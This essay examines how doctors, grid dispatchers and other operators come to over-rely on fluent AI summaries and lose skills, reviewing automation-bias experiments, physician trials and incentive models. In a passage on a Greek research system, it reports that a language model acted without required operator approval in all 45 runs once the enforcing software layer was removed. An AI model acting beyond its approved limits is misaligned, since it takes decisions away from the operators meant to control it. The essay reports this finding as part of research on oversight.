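# Operator deskilling and over-reliance on fluent AI summaries

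## People, advisory tools and why the final judgement is left to a person

Doctors, power-grid dispatchers, intelligence analysts and others who make decisions for a living increasingly work from summaries and recommendations written by AI systems. These systems are advisory tools, also known as decision support, which inform or recommend while a person decides. Engineers call that person the operator, though AI companies use the same word for a business that deploys a model. Researchers have two main worries. The first is over-reliance, in which the operator accepts wrong output when they could have known better. The second is deskilling, in which the operator loses a skill because the tool now does the work that exercised it. Both worries are decades older than large language models, but they now apply to many more jobs because these models can turn readings or notes into readable prose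 with advice attached.

### From instrument readings to a written summary

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test rig at Texas A&M University for studying small nuclear reactors. The rig contains no nuclear fuel. Four electric heaters warm a fluid, three connected loops carry the heat away, and a motorised rod stands in for a reactor's control rod. An operator running the rig from its instruments has 31 measurements to read, including temperatures around the loops, pressures, flow rates, voltage, current and the rod's position. To decide whether raising the power is safe, the operator has to know roughly what each number should be, which numbers move together, and how far the readings are from the limits (80 °C for the fluid, 200 °C for the heaters).

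Lim and colleagues added an assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When the operator types a question, the program attaches the current readings and a forecast from a "digital twin", a simulation of the rig that runs alongside the real one, and the model writes an answer. In the published example, the rig stood idle and the user asked about a demand for 1.89 kW of electrical power. The answer had headings for the present state, the forecast and the safety concerns. It included advice to move the rod gradually from 100% (fully inserted) to about 66%, with temperature limits to watch. This advice is a recommendation, meaning output that names a preferred option. An operator who acts on it is relying on the tool, a behaviour distinct from the attitude of trust. An operator who decides otherwise has made an override.

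The answer reads well, and Lim and colleagues count it a success, but its account of the loop temperatures is misleading in a way that is easy to miss. It describes them as "significantly lower than expected, indicating insufficient heat generation", but the "expected" values were the simulation's forecast for after the power increase. The rod was in, the power was zero and everything sat at about 26 °C, as it should on an idle rig. Anyone reading the instruments would see that the rig was switched off, but someone with only the summary might go looking for a fault. The answer also repeats the simulation's forecast of 5.33 kW of heating power without a margin of error, although the true figure was 5.00 kW. None of this matters much on a laboratory rig. Lim and colleagues report no trial with operators, so the example shows what such summaries look like but not how they affect the people who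 read them.

### Where in the work a tool can help

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a standard way to divide a job into four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Within one system, each function can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. On the Texas rig, sensors gather the data automatically, the simulation and the language model do most of the analysis, and the model proposes an action, but in the published example the operator is still the one to act.

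Parasuraman and colleagues meant the scheme as a guide for designers. Their primary criterion for judging any type and level of automation is its effect on human performance. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision are secondary. They put human performance first because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a designer who checks only whether the machine does its own part well overlooks how it affects the people working with it.

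"The human decides" can describe very different jobs. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on automation in aviation, reproduces a ten-level scale by the engineers Kaber and Endsley that sets out who monitors, generates the options, selects one and implements it. At the level they label "decision support", the person and the computer generate options together and the person selects one. Two levels further on, in the "rigid system", the computer alone generates the options and the person can select only from those. An operator who reads a summary with one recommendation at the bottom may be closer to the rigid system than the job description suggests.

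### What control-room assistants now do

The California Independent System Operator runs most of the state's electricity grid. Owners of power plants and lines must ask it before taking equipment out of service for maintenance, and its staff check each request because a wrong entry can cause trouble when the grid is running. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare the job to airport security in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. Staff validate the inputs, cross-reference other systems and run simulations. The company OATI built a language-model assistant for this work. It started with months of listening sessions involving more than 200 of the grid operator's people, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*.

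The tool has since gone from pilot to production. Khuhro, an executive of the vendor, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that more than 500 new requests concerning generators and 200 concerning transmission lines arrive each day across the western region that the California body oversees. Reviewing them takes analysts around 40 hours, or about three and a half minutes a request. The assistant processes the 500-odd requests for the next day in under eight minutes, about a second each, and produces a report flagging anomalies before the reviewers start work. Other parts of the system answer questions about procedures, with citations, and monitor critical outages as conditions change. Reviewers keep final authority and can see the evidence behind each recommendation. Khuhro gives figures for speed, but not for how often reviewers overrule a flag or how often a request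 that the tool passed turns out to be wrong.

A research system from Greece divides the work more strictly. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, confine the language model to choosing analyses from an approved list and explaining the results. Conventional software computes every number the operator sees, and the operator must approve any action with effects outside the analysis before it is carried out. These rules held in all 1,416 runs across four language models. When the researchers removed the software layer that enforces the rules, the same model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required it. The layer prevents unapproved actions, but it doesn't make the analysis right. The main model completed 93.7% of its tasks on a benchmark that included deliberately hostile inputs, and the rest failed.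 An approval button keeps the decision with the operator but doesn't ensure that the operator can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

### Four reasons to keep a person in the decision

Grid companies are emphatic that they want to keep the human operator. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of PJM, another large American grid operator, rules out autonomous operation and calls the human operator's discretion "more important than ever". There are four fairly distinct reasons for this view, and they require different skills.

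The most familiar reason for leaving the final judgement to a person is that the tool makes mistakes and someone should catch them. That person must be able to judge the case independently, or at least recognise an answer that cannot be right. The operator of the Texas rig would need to know what an idle rig looks like. The person must also stay attentive, and attention can lapse even in an operator with sound knowledge.

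People can also supply context that a tool lacks. A tool can work only from the information that reaches it, so its output may be faultless given those inputs and still be the wrong thing to do. A dispatcher may have heard by telephone that a repair crew is running late, or a doctor may see that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests. To supply what is missing, they need first-hand knowledge of the situation and a fair idea of what information the tool has received. Unprecedented situations pose a similar problem. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), by an engineer at a US government laboratory that develops control-room AI, lists extreme cases absent from the training data among the hurdles to adoption.

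A person may also have to take over when the tool fails altogether. This is the most demanding of the four roles because the operator needs the whole skill, without help from the tool, and usually when conditions are already difficult. An operator who checks the tool's answers reasonably well may still be poor at replacing it, because recognising a wrong answer is often easier than producing a right one.

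Finally, someone has to answer for the outcome. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists accountability and legal compliance, alongside the prevention of harm, among the purposes of human oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. As Mylonas and colleagues note, that category includes safety components in the electricity supply, where certified operators already make the switching decisions. To be accountable in more than name, an operator needs both the formal authority to decide and the skill to explain why they accepted a recommendation and what would have led them to reject it.

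Better tools weaken some of these reasons more than others. A more accurate tool leaves fewer errors for a person to catch, and one with more data feeds leaves fewer gaps to fill. The need for someone to take over depends much less on accuracy, since an excellent system can still lose power or its network connection. Accountability hardly depends on accuracy. So showing that a tool outperforms the operator rebuts only part of the case for a human decision-maker. The other reasons can be challenged too, since a second system might provide the backup, and the law could hold the company that deploys the tool responsible.

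### Bainbridge's argument

But using the tool may erode the skills that these roles require. The classic statement of this problem is *Ironies of Automation*, a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) about process plants and aircraft cockpits. It starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the parts the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the difficult ones. The operator now has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

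Taking over requires practice that the automation has removed. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade with disuse, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and because this sort of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Operators also need a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, a sense of what the plant is doing right now. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it, but someone who has to step in suddenly starts without it. Takeovers also require more skill than ordinary running did, because they happen when something is already wrong.

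Bainbridge thinks monitoring is the worse job, although it sounds easier, and calls it "an impossible task". People can't keep watch for rare events for much longer than half an hour, however motivated. More fundamentally, the company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check its work. A person can't follow the computer's reasoning at the computer's speed, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear what standard the person should apply.

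Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that later generations of operators would lack. The better an automated system works, the less often anyone has to intervene, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge suggested a spell of hands-on control in every shift or, where that was unrealistic, practice on a simulator. At one plant, operators apparently got their own practice by switching the process to manual on the night shift when no managers were present.

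Bainbridge briefly discussed tools that only advise. An operator following advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions alone, and gets no practice in being "intelligent". Bainbridge also speculated that people might learn less about a plant from a display so clear that they never had to think about it, and a good AI summary is similar to such a display.

Someone watching an automated plant may do nothing for weeks, however, whereas the reviewer in California still rules on a long list of requests every day. The reviewer now practises assessing the tool's answers rather than forming answers independently, and only evidence can settle whether this preserves the ability to form them. Mitchell and colleagues hold that Bainbridge's irony carries over to current AI, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper, and the research on skill loss that it draws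 on needs examining study by study.

### Two different losses

Bainbridge's argument conflates two problems that need different evidence. The first is that an operator accepts a wrong output. Researchers can count such cases whenever they know the right answer, and an afternoon's experiment may be enough. The second is that the operator's own skill declines over months or years. This decline may not show up in results while the tool is working, because the tool compensates for it. To detect it, someone has to measure what the operator can do without the tool, and preferably compare that with a measurement from before the tool was introduced.

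Over-reliance and deskilling can each occur without the other. A specialist with thirty years' experience and no loss of skill can accept a bad recommendation at the end of a long shift. A clinician whose skill has declined can go years without harming anyone, provided that the tool stays accurate and available. Over time, deskilling probably makes over-reliance worse, since a person who can no longer do the work will find it harder to notice the tool's mistakes. Fixing one problem can also worsen the other. Making the tool more accurate is the obvious way to reduce the number of wrong outputs that people accept, but if Bainbridge is right, it also gives them fewer occasions to practise.

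## Complacency and automation bias: unchecked output and wrong cues followed

Operators who accept a wrong output have often failed to check it, and researchers have two main terms for this. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. *Automation bias* means using the tool's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The two often occur together, because an operator who treats the tool's answer as the result of a search has little reason to do their own.

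Automation bias can produce an omission error, which is missing a problem because the tool did not report it, or a commission error, which is following a wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In California, for example, a tool flags anomalies in outage requests before reviewers start work. A reviewer would make an omission error by approving a request with a wrong date that the tool didn't flag, though the date is there to read. A reviewer would make a commission error if the tool flagged a sound request as clashing with another outage and the reviewer sent it back without opening the schedule.

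Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a more serious commission error by pilots in a simulator. They were flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and they had been reminded that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the warning system falsely indicated a fire, virtually all of them shut down an engine.

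On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They were suitably wary of the warning system but didn't act on it, so too much trust doesn't quite explain what they did. The earliest experiment on complacency also gives some reason to doubt the other obvious explanation, laziness.

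### Two experiments in simulated cockpits

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers measured how many of these the participants caught. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, at either a low or a high level, for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

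After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability. This suggests that participants stopped watching the automated task because they had other tasks to do. Laziness would probably have made them miss failures when monitoring was the only task too. The good result for monitoring alone may not extend to a whole shift, because the sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could keep watch for rare events.

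Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the details. Each of 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when passing certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The eight trials, each about eight minutes long, included 100 events in total. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong prompt for another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, but the gauges and the map were always correct.

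The table gives the average number of events a student handled correctly, counting any reaction to an unannounced event as correct. The unaided figure for the wrong prompts is calculated from the other figures by subtraction.

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
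| 6 events with a wrong prompt from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Over the whole session, however, the students with the aid did better. The published paper's abstract states that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid missed.

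The students, however, did only slightly better than the aid would have done alone. A student who pressed whatever button the aid named, and never looked at a gauge, would have scored 88. The students averaged 88.7, so a person with perfect instruments added less than one correct response in a hundred. They caught five or six of the aid's twelve failures but erred on about five of the occasions when it was right.

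The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directions by about as much. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations come from 39 people who answered the questions after the session, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour in hindsight.

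### How attention drifts away from a reliable tool

For years researchers studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both sets of studies and proposed a single model centred on attention.

The model starts with an operator who has several things to do at once. Checking the automated task takes time from the manual ones, which suffer visibly when neglected, so the operator always has a reason to check it less. How much less depends partly on the tool, since a reliable and consistent one seems to need little watching, and partly on the person, since some people are more willing than others to leave things to a machine. Attention can also lapse while an operator is looking straight at a gauge, so that they don't notice it contradicts the aid.

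The tool is right most of the time, so an operator who skips a check usually suffers no harm and gets more done. That experience makes later checks easier to skip. This feedback loop in the model explains why complacency takes time to appear, as it did in the 1993 experiment. Noticing a failure can interrupt the loop, but an operator who looks less often is also less likely to notice one. When the tool does fail, the result is an omission error if it gave no warning and a commission error if it gave wrong advice.

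Knowing the job well offers only partial protection against complacency, because complacency depends much more on experience with the tool than on ignorance of the job. An expert can recognize a wrong reading but still has to look at it, and every uneventful hour with a good tool makes the expert less likely to look. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

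In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, experience protected radiologists considerably, but not fully, against wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The product was simulated and had a high error rate, so these figures don't show how often radiologists follow wrong suggestions in ordinary practice.

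Parasuraman and Manzey's further conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias looks slightly too strong. In another experiment in the NASA report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on much the same task. Some learned only that they could verify the aid's directions, and others learned that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how people come to make them. This last group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 for students who had learned only that they could verify. The training did not reduce omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*.

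Three measures that a safety manager might try first did not reliably reduce either kind of error: instructing students to verify every direction, displaying the word "Verify" beside each direction on the screen, and ordering a second crew member to help monitor. The training reduced only commission errors, plausibly because a wrong prompt gives a forewarned person something to be suspicious of. With an omission error, the operator has to keep looking without a prompt.

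### What automation gains in routine work and loses in failures

In the students' experiment, each user gave about eleven more correct responses on routine events with the aid, and about six fewer when it failed. This is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally serious, but the aid does more harm than good if mistakes made when it fails are more than about 1.8 times as serious as routine ones. In a cockpit or a control room, the ratio could easily be higher.

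Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, looked for the same trade-off across 18 experiments. They ranked the systems by degree of automation, using the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished, from acquiring information to carrying out an action. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later functions, or more of any one function. They compared routine performance, performance when the automation failed, workload, and situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on).

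According to Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with weaker situation awareness and worse recovery from failures. These losses were most likely when a system moved from analysing information to selecting the action. An AI summary makes roughly this shift when it adds a recommendation.

Eighteen experiments are not many, and it isn't clear how well they apply to a real plant. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the engineer Kaber, doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. This is a good reason not to estimate the size of the loss in a control room from a student experiment, but a weaker reason to expect no loss there. The pilots who shut down an engine were working with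 a fairly realistic cockpit.

### When is it wrong not to check?

Calling an operator complacent implies that they should have checked more. Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that researchers had rarely shown this. If a system seldom fails and other tasks are pressing, checking it rarely may be the best use of an operator's attention. Even an operator who checks at ideal intervals will miss failures that occur between checks. Showing complacency therefore requires establishing how often a competent operator would have checked and showing that this operator checked less. Without that, as Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them, "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

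In the students' task, a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody reacted. A student who looked at the gauges every 20 seconds would miss about half of these events, even without any lapse of attention. Whether 20 seconds is too long depends on how much looking more often would worsen the steering and how serious a missed event is, so an operator can also check too often.

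*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the missing standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the schedule with the lowest penalty, which was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier research, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently by this standard. But they became more efficient over time, and complacency should have made them less so. The result supports the claim that people under-check reliable automation but casts doubt on complacency as the explanation. It also fits poorly with the feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which predicts that checking gets worse as uneventful experience builds up.

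Commission errors are harder to excuse with Moray and Inagaki's argument, which concerns how often to look when nothing has prompted a check. A student whose aid indicated that a gauge was in the red knew exactly where and when to look, and could check at a glance. Someone might still defend skipping the check because the aid was nearly always right, but that defence has to rest on the aid's accuracy rather than the difficulty of watching everything at once.

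The objection limits when anyone can fairly call someone complacent, but it doesn't rule out complacency. An employer who blames a reviewer for complacency should be able to say how often reviewers ought to check, and to show that they have time to do so.

### Trained physicians with ChatGPT

The aids in the cockpit experiments gave short prompts about events that lasted seconds. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested written advice from a language model. Their participants, 44 physicians in Pakistan, had good reason to be careful with it because they had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

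Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference material and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to a control group that received the model's recommendations unaltered, and 22 to a group that received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The trial's registration, which MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* reproduces, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

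Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. For diagnostic reasoning, the control group averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The preprint reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the single most likely diagnosis, the control group scored 90.5% and the other group 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

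These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affected physicians who read it. They appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, where it was about 23 points before adjustment. Also, roughly three in ten physicians did not consult ChatGPT at all.

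Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. In the registration that MedPath reproduces, the leading diagnosis is worth up to 18 points and each correct finding is worth one. An entry from April 2025, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives the leading diagnosis at most two points. Under the heavier weighting, the main score depends largely on whether the physician named the right disease. But the separate result for the leading diagnosis doesn't depend on that weighting, and it shows a drop at least as large.

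Twenty hours of training evidently did not fully protect these physicians from automation bias. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has since tested warning cues as an additional protection.

A more important gap is that every physician had access to ChatGPT. The study compared advice that was sometimes wrong with advice without planted errors, so it doesn't show whether physicians would do better with no advice. It also can't separate two possible effects. Some physicians may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because the recommendation named another, which is automation bias. Others may have had no good answer to begin with and lacked the help that the control group received. A third group working without AI would have distinguished these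 effects, as the unaided students did in the cockpit experiment.

An error rate of one half is also far higher than a hospital would tolerate in a tool it had chosen. Rarer errors would expose fewer patients to bad advice. But if Parasuraman and Manzey are right about the feedback loop, physicians would be more likely to miss each error, because they would have seen so many good recommendations before it.

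## Over-reliance and sensible deference: how much agreement is too much

In ordinary work, most of a good tool's output is right, so an operator who accepts nearly all of it may be doing the job well. Experiments that plant errors can make such agreement look like a fault. A hospital that finds its doctors accept 95% of recommendations has learned very little, because careful doctors using an excellent tool and inattentive doctors using a mediocre one could both accept that many.

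### Four outcomes

An operator can err by accepting a tool's wrong output or by overriding a right one. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. An operator who replaced only the 100 wrong outputs, each with the correct answer, would agree with the tool 90% of the time and get every case right. An operator who accepted all the wrong outputs and overrode 100 of the right ones would also agree 90% of the time, but would get only 800 cases right.

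Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance only if the operator could have spotted the error from the information available, which is sometimes impossible. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct output in favour of one's own worse judgement. To measure either, researchers need the correct answer to each case and some evidence of what the operator would have decided without the tool.

One way to measure reliance is to ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one then suggests over-reliance, while keeping a wrong answer after seeing a right one suggests under-reliance. But committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice. Researchers can avoid this by giving the same cases to a similar group without the tool, but they then learn only how the groups differ on average, not how the advice changed each person's answer.

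### Two operators, one thousand cases

Two hypothetical operators use the same tool but make different mistakes. Operator A is fairly suspicious, and Operator B is more trusting. We assume that whoever overrides a wrong output replaces it with the right answer.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right output accepted | 870 | 895 |
| Right output overridden | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong output overridden | 40 | 20 |
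| Wrong output accepted | 60 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 910 | 915 |
| Agreement with the tool | 93% | 97.5% |
| Total cost if an uncaught error costs 10 and a wrongful override 1 | 630 | 805 |

Both operators do better than the tool alone, and B makes slightly more correct decisions than A. But A is clearly better if an uncaught error is ten times as serious as a wrongful override, and is still better at anything above 1.25 times.

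The table leaves open whether A is better at recognising errors or merely quicker to object. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of true cases in which the person says yes. F is the false alarm rate, the share of false cases in which the person says yes. Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. The first result, d', is sensitivity, or how well the person tells true cases from false ones. It is zero for someone who is guessing. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much evidence the person demands before saying yes. It is positive if the person is reluctant to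 say yes and negative if they say it readily.

Operator A overrides 40% of wrong outputs (hits) and 3.3% of correct ones (false alarms), which gives a sensitivity of 1.58 and a criterion of 1.04. Operator B overrides 20% of wrong outputs and 0.6% of correct ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.70 and a criterion of 1.69. The difference in sensitivity means little, since two more wrongful overrides by B would erase it. B is no worse than A at telling good output from bad, but needs much stronger evidence before objecting. Sending B on a course in spotting errors would probably waste the employer's money, and it might be better to explain the consequences of missing an error.

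If the cost ratio is ten to one, neither operator objects often enough. Under the theory's usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, someone with A's sensitivity would minimise the total cost with a criterion just below zero. They would catch about 80 errors and wrongly override about 210 right answers, at a cost of about 410. Only about 770 decisions would be correct, far fewer than the tool would get right alone. Overriding this often is sensible where a wrongful override means an unnecessary second test, but not where it means the wrong treatment.

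The same formulas can describe judgements about the case itself, such as whether a suspect matches the evidence, rather than about the tool. Benk and Miller used them this way in an experiment where recommendations lowered people's criterion without detectably changing their accuracy, a shift that accuracy figures alone would not have shown.

### The case for deferring to a better adviser

Deferring to a tool means letting its answer outweigh one's own when the two conflict. There is now a strong case for deferring to some tools. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a test of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses in steps. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it selects questions about the patient's history and identifies which examination findings matter, then orders tests and uses the results to order more, revising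 its hypotheses throughout.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system named the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

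With a gap of that size, a physician who disagreed with the system would need evidence strong enough to overcome odds of nearly four to one. Deferring changes the result only when exactly one of the two is right. The system was wrong in 17% of the difficult cases, so the physician alone can have been right in at most 17%. If we assume the full 17%, which favours the physicians most, the 47-point gap means the system alone was right in 64%. The system was therefore right in 64 of every 81 cases where only one of them was, or 79%.

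The same calculation supports deference much less strongly when the adviser's lead is small. In the study covered by Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct emergency-room diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. On the reading most favourable to the physicians, the model was right in only 58% of the cases where exactly one of them was right, so modest extra evidence would justify overriding it.

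Microsoft's test could not include that extra evidence. Its physicians worked alone, without specialist colleagues, and on simulated cases rather than real patients. EconoTimes also notes that the scores don't show whether the system would improve care in a hospital. These are good reasons to expect a smaller gap on a ward, but they don't show that the gap would vanish. A doctor who overrides such a system should be able to name what it was missing.

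A silly mistake is a weaker reason to override the tool than it seems. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the hypothesis that people judge an AI by what humans find easy or hard. We would have little confidence in a person who could not count the r's in "strawberry" to do anything harder. But an AI that makes mistakes no human would make may still do better than people at tasks people find hard.

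If deferring to a better adviser is right, adding a person to a good system should sometimes make the results worse, and it does. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Adding the person tended to lower performance when the AI was better, though adding the AI tended to help when the person was better. This comparison is demanding because a pair can do better than the unaided person and still fall short of the AI.

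Those experiments predate most of the tools now in use, so the size of the loss they measured applies to older tools. The pattern still appears in newer reviews. In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) writes that human-AI teams tend to do worse than AI alone in judgement and decision tasks but gain in content creation and in formulating problems. The review is a broad synthesis with no new trials, so it can't settle whether the average holds for current models.

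Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study, led by Alex Moehring and collaborators, that suggests how a team loses the benefit of a good tool. The AI tool outperformed about three-quarters of the hundreds of professional radiologists studied, yet those with access to it did about as well, on average, as those without. Those with access did adjust their assessments to its predictions, but they gave it too little weight compared with their own judgement and forgot that they and the tool were often looking at the same information.

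A faint shadow on a scan may lead both a radiologist to suspect pneumonia and the tool to report a raised probability of it. A radiologist who then treats the tool's report as independent confirmation has counted the shadow twice. In Moehring's study, this double-counting worsened performance when the tool was uncertain. Neither problem would show up in a tally of accepted errors, and telling radiologists to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, would not fix both.

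Moehring suggests automating the decisions on which the AI's confidence is high and having people focus on the harder ones. The organisation would then openly defer to the AI, rather than leave a person to approve each case in name only.

### What vigilance costs

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that as an AI tool improves, it becomes more expensive for an organisation to get a person to look for the tool's rare errors. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a more general version of the argument.

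The tool is wrong with probability p. A worker chooses a level of effort, e, between 0 and 1. Effort of 0.5 catches half of the tool's errors, and in general effort costs the worker e²/2 in time and concentration. The employer can't see the effort, only whether the final answer is correct, and so pays a bonus R for each correct answer. Extra effort changes the answer only when the tool is wrong, so its expected reward is R × p for each unit. A worker who cares only about pay and effort will therefore choose:

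e = R × p

To get the worker to catch half of the tool's errors, the employer must offer a bonus of 5 if the tool errs in one case in ten, 50 if it errs in one in a hundred, and 500 if it errs in one in a thousand. The worker's cost of effort is 0.125 in all three cases. Nearly all of the bonus money goes to answers the worker would have got right by pressing "accept".

Spot checks and better bonus schedules don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on observed accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. Their model doesn't allow fines.

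Checking also becomes less valuable as errors become rarer. If errors are ten times rarer, the same effort catches a tenth as many and, in the simple case, requires a bonus ten times as high. A rational employer may then give up on human checking, even if a vigilant person working with the AI would produce the best results. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the alternatives are to limit or delay the AI, to rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or to choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

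Doctors and dispatchers don't work for bonuses. They care about preventing blackouts and harm to patients, and some could lose a licence. These motives surely help, but the harm that any one check can be expected to prevent also shrinks with p, and conscientious people with other urgent work will notice this. They may also misjudge p. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's capability affect their effort, and so whether a better AI produces a better team.

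Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the tool give a wrong answer in a small, random share of cases and pay a bonus only when the worker corrects one of these planted errors. In the simple version above, planting errors in 5% of cases and paying 10 for each one corrected produces effort of 0.5 however accurate the tool is, with an expected bonus of 0.25 a case. Planted errors might also keep operators from concluding, after a long run of good output, that checking is pointless.

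The method works only if the planted errors resemble natural ones, since workers who can tell them apart will save their effort for the planted ones. Yin and colleagues' main example was data labelling, where a false label can be corrected afterwards. In a hospital, somebody would have to make sure that a planted error the doctor missed never reached the patient.

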